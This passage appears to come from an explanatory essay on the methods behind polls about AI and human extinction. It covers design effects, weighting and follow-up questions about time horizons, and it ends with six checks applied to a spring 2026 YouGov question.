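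The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, so it was about as precise as an unweighted survey of 790 people (1,320 ÷ 1.67). Without weighting, the margin of error would have been about 2.7 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 1.67 gives roughly the 3.48 points that Annenberg reports.

With the same design effect, each version would need about 2,290 people instead of 1,370. The full experiment would need about 20,600 people instead of 12,350, and the pooled version about 6,900 instead of 4,100. YouGov's one-day American sample would be just large enough for the full experiment, but its British sample would now be too small even for the pooled version.

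Annenberg's design effect isn't unusually high. The weights in YouGov's spring 2026 poll on AI had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which implies a design effect of about 1.65 (1 + 0.809²). The most heavily weighted respondent in that poll counted almost 100 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

The pollster may be able to avoid much of this problem by comparing unweighted answers. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, studied survey experiments run through YouGov and found that weighted and unweighted estimates of an effect did not appear to differ substantially. They consider unweighted comparisons often sufficient for finding out whether an effect exists, provided the sample is broadly representative.

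Unweighted comparisons mislead when groups that are underrepresented in the sample react differently to the wording. Suppose leaving out the date raises agreement by 10 points among young people and by 2 among everyone else. If young people are 30% of the population but only 20% of the sample, the unweighted effect is 3.6 points and the true one is 4.4. The pollster would correctly conclude that the date matters but would underestimate how much. A sensible approach is to test for an effect without weights and then estimate its size with weights, which widen the margin of error.

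### Which period did people have in mind?

A follow-up question could show how people interpret an undated question. Right after it, the pollster could ask, "When you answered, what period were you thinking of?" and offer six answers: the next 10 years, 11 to 50 years, 51 to 100 years, more than 100 years, no particular period, and don't know.

If most people in the undated groups chose "the next 10 years", a small gap between the undated and ten-year versions would be easy to explain, since both groups had answered nearly the same question. If most chose "no particular period", the same gap would suggest that people had judged whether AI is dangerous without thinking about time. The dated groups should get the follow-up too, because it would identify people who missed or ignored the date. If many people who read "within the next 10 years" report thinking of the next century, the date's effect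 will look smaller than it is among those who took it into account.

Fixed options are more practical than a blank text box. Rethink Priorities left an open question about extinction out of a large survey because written answers would have taken too much time and money. When people type a year, a few very distant answers can also distort the average. Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans to predict which year other members of the public would name for AI systems having subjective experience, and the median prediction was 2050 but the average was 2118.

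Some people will have had no period in mind and will make one up when the pollster asks the follow-up question. The pollster also can't conclude that thinking of the next ten years *made* people more worried, because people who were already worried may be more likely to think of the near future.

### Why not ask everyone about every date?

Asking each person about all three horizons would require far fewer respondents than asking separate groups, because comparing a person's answers with each other is more precise than comparing them with other people's. For example, opposition to new local data centers rose by about 12 points between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys. The 95% confidence interval for that rise was 9.7 points wide when Annenberg treated the surveys as separate samples, but 7.1 points wide when it compared each person's two answers. Separate samples would need almost twice as many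 people to match the narrower interval.

But those people answered months apart, whereas someone who sees all three horizons within a minute can adjust each answer to fit the previous one. Such answers can show whether individuals follow the ordering rule, but not how people would have answered a poll that gave only one date.

A pollster can ask each person one randomly chosen version of the question and later ask about a second date. The pollster uses only the first answers to measure the effect of the date and the outcome, then compares them with the second answers to see how many people are inconsistent.

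### Judging a published figure

Until somebody runs such an experiment, readers have to judge polls that weren't designed to answer this question. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong, and each uses information that the American Association for Public Opinion Research wants pollsters to publish or that appears in a full table of results. The table applies the six checks to YouGov's spring 2026 question about AI and the end of the human race.

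| What to find | What to look for | YouGov's question |
|---|---|---|
| Full wording | Judgement, named outcome and date | Concern about "the end of the human race on Earth", no date |
| Categories added together | Which answers make up the headline share | "Very" and "somewhat" concerned, with every answer published separately |
| "Don't know" share | Whether people could choose it, and whether the percentages include them | "Not sure" was an option, and the percentages include it |
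| Preceding questions | Anything that could bring danger to mind | 29 published questions came first, nearly all about AI or work |
| Field dates | Major news just before or during the poll | 31 March to 2 April 2026, months before September's warnings |
| Sponsor | Who paid, and whether they wanted a particular answer | No outside sponsor named |

The preceding questions are the weak point. Just before asking about the end of the human race, YouGov asked whether people trusted US military leaders or the military's AI systems more to make decisions about deadly force, which may have raised respondents' concern. YouGov also notes that it left 55 other questions out of the published results, so readers can't tell whether they were related or came first. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) includes any earlier material that might reasonably be expected to influence the reported answers.

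AAPOR's list also covers how the pollster found its respondents and whether AI generated any of the responses. For opt-in panels like YouGov's, AAPOR says pollsters should report a margin of error only if they also describe in detail the statistical model behind it and how they checked the model's assumptions. YouGov's methodology note gives a margin of 3.8 points and lists the characteristics used for weighting, but it doesn't explain why the margin should hold for volunteers.

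Other polls are harder to check. Jain gives the sample size and dates of The Argument's poll, but only paying readers can see the full tables.

YouGov's figure passes most of the checks and is good evidence of how many Americans said they were concerned when asked at the end of a long set of questions about AI.
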